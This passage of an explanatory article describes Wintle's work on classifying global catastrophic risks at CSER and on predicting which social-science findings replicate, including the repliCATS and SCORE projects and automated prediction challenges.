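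The strength of this argument depends on numbers that the classification doesn't supply. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of an impact, an eruption and a war this century are 1, 2 and 7 in 1,000, and that each would starve the same number of people. A perfect asteroid defence would then prevent a tenth of the expected deaths, and a food programme that saved half of those who would otherwise starve in each case would prevent half, but complete nuclear disarmament would prevent seven tenths. A war might also destroy the factories and trade routes that an emergency food programme needs.

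Avin and colleagues acknowledge that probability, effectiveness and cost all matter, and that helping against several threats doesn't automatically make a policy a priority. The classification can show which policies are worth comparing, help a government decide which specialists to call when a new threat appears, and help researchers find combinations of system and spread that nobody has studied.

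### The laboratory leak and the missing dimension

The paper's table classifies eight scenarios, but only by critical system and spread mechanism. Avin and colleagues use pandemics to explain why they left out the third dimension. One pandemic might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a pathogen escaped from a laboratory. Both would attack the same parts of the body and spread in the same ways, so they occupy the same cells.

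They differ in what went wrong beforehand. A laboratory leak could involve a careless or badly trained worker, an employer with too few staff or the wrong incentives, and weak monitoring and enforcement at a higher level. Each of these failures needs its own remedy, and none of the remedies would improve the monitoring of farm animals. Adding all such failures to the classification would split every scenario into many smaller ones, so the authors stopped at two dimensions and hoped others would help to fill in the third.

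That is a reasonable decision for a first paper, but it leaves the classification least developed where governments have the most influence. A regulator can inspect a laboratory, for example, but nobody can change how a virus travels through the air.

The eight scenarios are weaponised AI, the three that block sunlight, natural pandemics, engineered pathogens, ecosystem collapse, and the shock if a scheme to cool the planet suddenly stopped. In 2018 the authors considered nuclear winter and engineered pandemics relatively well established, but counted accidents with advanced AI and its use as a weapon among the more speculative threats. They gave no probabilities or dates. Among other things, they suggested making critical digital systems more resilient to error and malice, which would help against several threats besides AI. Wintle herself appears to have published no view on AI risk or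 on when advanced AI will arrive.

### Other ways to divide up the risk

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), organise threats by the stage at which people could stop them. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. An extinction has to get past all three, so its probability is a product:

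chance of extinction = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes global × chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone

If each of the three chances is 10%, they multiply to 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of them halves the result, so it makes sense to work on whichever is cheapest to halve. If the easy improvements at each stage run out as spending grows, the best plan will usually be to divide the money among the stages, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend.

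They give two reasons for departing from Avin and colleagues. They are concerned only with extinction, so they need to ask what might save the last survivors. They also want to know why a threat gets past a defence, whichever system it attacks. Their scheme classes a laboratory leak as an accident and a terrorist release as malicious, even if the pathogen is the same, because different policies would prevent them. Restricting access to dangerous information, for example, might stop many kinds of malicious attack.

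This makes their scheme better for choosing among preventive policies, while the 2018 paper's longer list of systems is better for finding a weak point that several threats share. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the two as complementary.

Both schemes follow one threat at a time. A more recent approach starts from the worldwide system of trade, technology and politics on which most people now depend. That system creates many of the threats and determines how much damage they do. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the world lost billions of dollars in trade. Connections let countries cover one another's small shortages, but they also let large failures spread. Similarly, tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall makes each one less likely to fall, but means that if they do fall, they all fall at once.

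Avin and colleagues' spread mechanisms capture part of this, since they include transport and digital networks. They don't explain why companies and governments keep creating new dangers, or why the world's food has come to depend on a few staple grains and a few big suppliers. Nobody can map the whole system, so the wider approach is harder to turn into a specific plan.

### How CSER has used the classification

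The 2018 paper provided a framework for much of CSER's later research, according to the introductory note in a 2024 reprint. In its evidence to Parliament, CSER recommended that the committee analyse extreme risks along the same three dimensions. It also advised the government to invest in systems that several threats could damage, such as power, food and information sharing, instead of preparing for one hazard at a time. The evidence, which Wintle did not co-author, describes horizon scanning with the IDEA protocol as one of CSER's methods.

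Avin and colleagues also wanted specialists to keep the classification up to date by writing short summaries of the evidence in their fields, which editors would collect. They suggested recruiting these specialists through group elicitation. That suggestion seems to reflect Wintle's influence, although the paper doesn't record who contributed which idea. CSER has since built a system that does part of what they proposed, using volunteers and machine learning to find new research on catastrophic risks.

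In 2018, the classification's list of problems that needed more attention included how people would manage if a pandemic restricted human contact. A footnote at that point in the 2024 reprint says that nobody has updated the text since COVID-19.

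## Return to Melbourne: predicting which research findings will replicate

The issues in a horizon scan can take decades to develop, so it is hard to check whether the experts chose well. Predictions about published research findings are easier to check, because someone can run the study again. By August 2019 Wintle was working on such predictions with Fidler, one of her doctoral supervisors. Fidler's group at Melbourne, then called the Interdisciplinary MetaResearch Group and now called MetaMelb, works on metascience, the study of how scientists do research and how reliable their results are.

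A finding is replicable if it appears again when researchers test the same question on new data. Of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, 49% replicated, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), and the effects were typically less than half as large as in the original studies. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong. The second study may have had too few participants, or the settings may have differed in a way nobody noticed.

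Replications are expensive and do little for a researcher's career. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, mention a project that planned to repeat 193 cancer experiments but couldn't design any of the replications without asking the original authors for details. If people could predict replication results reasonably well, funders could save replications for important findings whose reliability is in doubt.

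### repliCATS and the SCORE programme

The US defence research agency DARPA paid for a large test of this idea, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which began in 2019. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, then a manager at the agency, wanted a kind of credit score for science that would show which findings could support a policy. The ultimate aim was to produce the scores automatically.

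The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, took claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and coordinated replications of some of them. Two teams collected predictions from people. Fidler led repliCATS (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science), which used the IDEA protocol, and a rival team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. Three more teams built automated systems, with the human predictions as their benchmark.

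*Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023), on which Wintle is third author, describes how the Melbourne team adapted the protocol. Participants read a summary of one claim, with its main statistics and a link to the paper it came from. They then used the protocol's three-step question to estimate the probability that a replication would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. An online platform showed each group its members' answers and written reasons, so members could work together in a room or from different countries.

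The repliCATS groups assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months and another 900 in a second phase. In the workshops, groups averaged less than half an hour per claim. A prediction market needs many people to make many trades, and its prices don't show why traders doubt a claim. The repliCATS groups wrote down their reasons, which can also reveal problems that a replication would miss, such as an experiment that gives the same result every time but is a poor test of the theory behind it.

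### The 2023 study

Wintle led the study that tested whether this procedure works. She wrote the analysis plan before seeing the data, which her colleagues had already collected, and helped write the quiz that participants took.

The data came from a two-day workshop in Rotterdam in 2019, held alongside a conference on improving psychological science. The organisers randomly assigned 25 of the 156 participants to this study, in five groups of five. Every group assessed the same 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, all with known replication results. The researchers had picked these from a database of 341, keeping only claims whose replications had a high chance of detecting a real effect and dropping ten that had been in the news. Participants had about 15 minutes to read each claim and answer alone, then about 15 minutes to discuss it before answering again.

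The average estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). Earlier prediction markets on the projects that supplied the claims had been 71% to 86% accurate, and surveys 58% to 86%. With only 25 claims, though, a true accuracy anywhere between about 65% and 94% would fit the result by the usual formula.

Fraser and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC) for the same data. This is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen claim that didn't. The groups' AUC was 0.94, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

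The 25 participants made 625 pairs of estimates. After discussion, 254 best estimates improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. Those that improved moved 13 percentage points on average and those that got worse moved 11, so the 625 estimates moved an average of about three points in the right direction. The mean Brier score fell by 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.04. Moving from 60% to 64% on a claim that then replicates lowers the score by about the same amount. Twenty of the 25 participants became more accurate.

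Like the forecasting tournament, the study had no control group without discussion. The written comments make up for this a little by showing specific things participants learned from discussion. One lowered their estimate from 70% to 50% after discovering that the sample size didn't match the reported statistics. Another went from 75% to 40% after hearing that the original authors had run several tests on an existing dataset. Wintle and colleagues say participants most often used discussion to correct or clarify what the claim was.

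### Who predicted well

People who rated themselves as more expert across the 25 claims were no more accurate than the others. They also changed their estimates slightly less after discussion, and those with low self-rated expertise improved the most. Education and publications didn't predict accuracy either, much as in the 2010 workshops.

The width of a person's range was more informative. For every ten points of extra width, the best estimate in the first round was about 2.4 points further from the truth. This held when comparing single judgements but not when comparing people, so range width can't identify a good forecaster in advance. The relationship is also partly arithmetic, because someone whose best guess is 95% has little room above it and will tend to give a narrow range, and extreme guesses score well whenever they are on the correct side.

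The quiz had 22 questions on statistics and earlier metascience. Wintle and her colleagues had predicted that people with high quiz scores would be more accurate, particularly before discussion. The correlation between quiz score and error, as measured by the Brier score, was −0.34 before discussion (not statistically significant) and −0.46 afterwards (significant). The 12 statistics questions accounted for most of this relationship. Each additional correct answer on those was associated with a Brier score about 0.009 lower after discussion, so five more correct answers would correspond to a larger reduction in error than the discussion itself produced. Knowing the results of past metascience projects made little difference, as someone might learn from them that about half of findings replicate but not which ones.

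As part of the study, three analysts sorted participants' written comments into 24 categories of reason, such as sample size or the plausibility of the effect, and counted how many different categories each person used. People who used more kinds of reason were more accurate, but the relationship was weak. It accounted for about 17% of the variation in accuracy before discussion and 15% after it, and the second result was just short of statistical significance.

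It isn't clear what this count measures. The analysts didn't judge whether a reason was good, and participants could use the same reason in opposite ways. Some trusted a claim because its effect was large, while others thought the effect was too large to be true. Participants also left about half of the comment boxes blank, so someone who thought carefully but typed little would get a low score. More accurate participants mentioned effect sizes and reputations more often, and they were more likely to say a claim was outside their expertise. But with 24 categories, about one would pass the usual significance test by chance.

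The choice of participants is a bigger worry. Twenty-one of the 25 worked in psychology, and most were graduate students or early-career researchers. They had come to a conference for people who care about replication, and the results they were predicting were already public. Facilitators told anyone who knew a result to stay out of the discussion, but the analysts still found 22 comments that suggested prior knowledge. Fraser and colleagues expected some of this and advise caution about the 84% figure.

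### Predicting results that nobody knew yet

A later study avoided this problem by collecting the predictions separately from the replications and not telling participants or the team running the groups the replication results. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) used 100 claims from preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Wintle is the fourth author and helped to write the first draft. The researchers compared 98 experienced people, who had all taken part in repliCATS before, with 88 undergraduates from the University of North Carolina, and expected the experienced group to do better.

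Other researchers completed 29 replications with enough statistical power to count, and 19 of them succeeded. After discussion, beginners had classified 69% of claims correctly and experienced participants 61%. The evidence for this difference is weak. It was barely significant, and it was not significant in an analysis of only the 24 replications with the most power. On a measure that uses the size of each error, the two groups were practically equal. Beginners also gave higher estimates in general, which improves accuracy when two thirds of the claims replicate.

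Those percentages are for individuals. When the researchers pooled the estimates within each group, the beginners' scores rose from 59% before discussion to 66% after it, while the experienced groups' scores fell from 69% to 64%. The table compares these results with those of the Replication Markets team, which assessed the same claims, and with the score for predicting that every claim would replicate.

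| Method | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Predicting success every time | 66% |
| Experienced groups, after discussion | 64% |
| Beginner groups, after discussion | 66% |
| Prediction market, final price | 69% |
| Survey, simple average | 72% |
| Survey, five top-ranked forecasters | 76% |
| Prediction market, starting price | 76% |

The groups therefore did no better on this measure than someone who always said yes, and their estimates correlated only weakly with the outcomes. The market's starting prices, shown in the last row, did better than the people who had read the papers. The organisers set these prices from the original p-value alone, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Claims with a p-value of 0.001 or less started at 0.8, and all the others at 0.3 or 0.4. Trading then made the prices less accurate. With so few replications,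 76% is only three more correct answers than always saying yes, so this is not strong evidence for p-values, but it suggests that the groups' half-hour of work per claim added little in this case.

Marcoci and colleagues write that both methods performed less well than would be desirable in practice. They point out that the claims covered many unfamiliar subjects, from lockdown humour in Italy to deaths among older Mexicans, and that the pandemic kept changing. Some replications also used existing data instead of repeating the original study, and the experienced groups classified only 54% of these correctly, compared with 72% of those with newly collected data.

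In the later study, neither quiz scores nor experience of preregistration (publishing the plan for a study before running it) predicted accuracy, although both had been among the more promising signs of a good forecaster in the 2023 study. This evidence is limited because each person had assessed only about three of the 29 claims, compared with 25 in the 2023 study.

### The SCORE results

The main SCORE results came out in April 2026. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Wintle's Melbourne colleague Fallon Mody and 33 co-authors compared predictions from both human teams with the results of 37 high-powered replications. The Center for Open Science gives success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, using each team's best measure. The paper's abstract reverses the two figures, but they differ by only one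 claim.

The typical results are more useful than the best ones, because picking the best measure after seeing the outcomes overstates both teams' accuracy. Median accuracy was 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%) and 73% for the markets (range 68% to 76%). Across 37 claims, the best and worst repliCATS results differed by seven claims. That range probably reflects the many ways of combining people's estimates. The project's public dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes 38 of them.

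Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76. This is the fairest figure to compare with the 0.94 from Rotterdam, because AUC doesn't depend on how many of the claims replicated. The drop is large, but 0.76 is still clearly better than guessing. The 84% now looks like a favourable result on a small set of claims that suited the participants, and about 70% seems a better guide to what the method achieves on published social science.

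### Can machines do it instead?

SCORE's three automated systems, one of which ran a prediction market with bots as traders, did worse than people at predicting which claims would replicate. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the systems reproduced the general spread of human judgements fairly well but couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The researchers had designed the systems to predict what human experts would say, so even a system that did this perfectly would have copied the experts' mistakes.

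The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to anyone in a three-round competition that began in 2025. Teams trained models on past replications and gave each new claim a score between 0 and 1. The benchmark was a Brier score of 0.25, the result of always answering 0.5.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
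|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

These figures come from the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, which uses each team's best model and so makes the teams look better. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The second-round results are not far below those of the human teams in SCORE, though those teams assessed different claims.

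In the third round the models still ranked claims almost as well, but their probabilities were too high. The claims now came from a project on health behaviour, and 46% of them replicated, compared with 55% in the previous round. Teams had seen the earlier results and may have expected a similar rate. The repliCATS groups also did worse when they moved from familiar psychology experiments to pandemic preprints, so both people and models seem to have trouble with a new kind of claim. But the models have improved quickly, and they can score thousands of papers.

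### Clearer probabilities, peer review and preregistration

In 2019 Wintle also led a study of verbal probabilities such as "very likely", which different readers take to mean quite different numbers. Printing the intended numerical range in brackets beside the words helped readers understand them as the writer meant. The IDEA protocol avoids the problem by asking for numbers from the start.

*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (2022) argues that journal editors can't reliably pick the best reviewers, so they should borrow methods from structured elicitation, such as private first judgements and a clear rule for combining them. Alexandru Marcoci, who also led the COVID-19 study, led the paper, and Wintle was seventh of its nine authors. Transparency seems a good reason to adopt the proposal. The replication studies support it only partly, since they show that discussion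 often improves predictions of whether a paper's findings will replicate. Reviewers also have to judge whether a paper is original or important, which no later experiment can settle.

Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Ecologists who build models often say they can't preregister, because they have to keep revising a model as they learn how it behaves. Gould, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *‘But I can't preregister my research’*, propose an adaptive version that allows for these revisions. They tried it on a model of how releasing water from dams affects riverbank plants in Victoria. Wintle, the ninth of ten authors, helped with the figures and with revising the text, according to the preprint.

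### Her present post

In June 2026 the University of Melbourne listed Wintle as Senior Lecturer in Environmental Science in its School of Agriculture, Food and Ecosystem Sciences. It also listed a 2022 university interdisciplinary research award for the repliCATS project and a 2025 paper on strips of cleared or thinned vegetation that help firefighters control bushfires.

Her connection with MetaMelb is less clear. QAEco still describes her as a research fellow at MetaMelb, but in October 2026 MetaMelb's *People* page didn't list her among its current team, affiliates or past members.
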